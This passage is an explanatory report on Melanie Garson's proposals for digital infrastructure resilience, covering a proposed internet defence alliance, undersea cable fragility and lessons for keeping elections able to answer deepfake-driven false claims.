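Garson's main proposal for governments is a Digital Infrastructure Defence Alliance, which she described to UCL Uncovering Politics as a kind of "NATO for the internet". It would build on the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a statement of principles that about 60 governments and partners backed in 2022. Members would guarantee one another's internet access, coordinate regulation and investment, and deal with technology companies together. With that guarantee, a country that depended on Chinese equipment could vote against China on internet standards without fear of losing its connection.

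Furlong and Garson urged Britain in January 2023 to bring the signatories together, but the alliance remains a proposal. It could help a government stay online during an attack, so that officials could still publish a correction, but it would not stop anyone from making or sharing a deepfake. Companies own much of the infrastructure that members would promise to protect, so the guarantee would be worth little without the companies' cooperation.

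Wheatley, in *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation*, finds no specific rule in international law against election interference. He says that Britain needs to clarify its position on how the law applies to state cyber operations against elections.

Garson also complains that generative AI draws attention away from old infrastructure such as cables and power grids, which she calls the "what lies beneath" problem. In 2024 she told ITSPmagazine that a minor movement of the seabed had recently cut a major cable and taken much of West Africa offline. When the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea, her first worry was the cables beneath it. One was later damaged, perhaps by accident, and she said this affected 24% of the traffic between East and West. She advised security companies to "look down the stack". Her examples show that the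 infrastructure is fragile, but she gave no figures for spending or staff to show that people neglect it because of their interest in AI.

Garson told Schenker in *Interview Of The Week, Melanie Garson, Cyber Resilience Expert* that organisations should first find the systemic risk "and then design escalators". People can still walk up a stopped escalator, she explained, though more slowly, whereas people in a broken lift are stuck until someone rescues them.

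These remarks concerned infrastructure and cyber resilience, not deepfakes, but the principle also applies to running an election. An electoral authority that keeps paper records of the count and can announce results by radio as well as online can still answer a false claim when its website is down.
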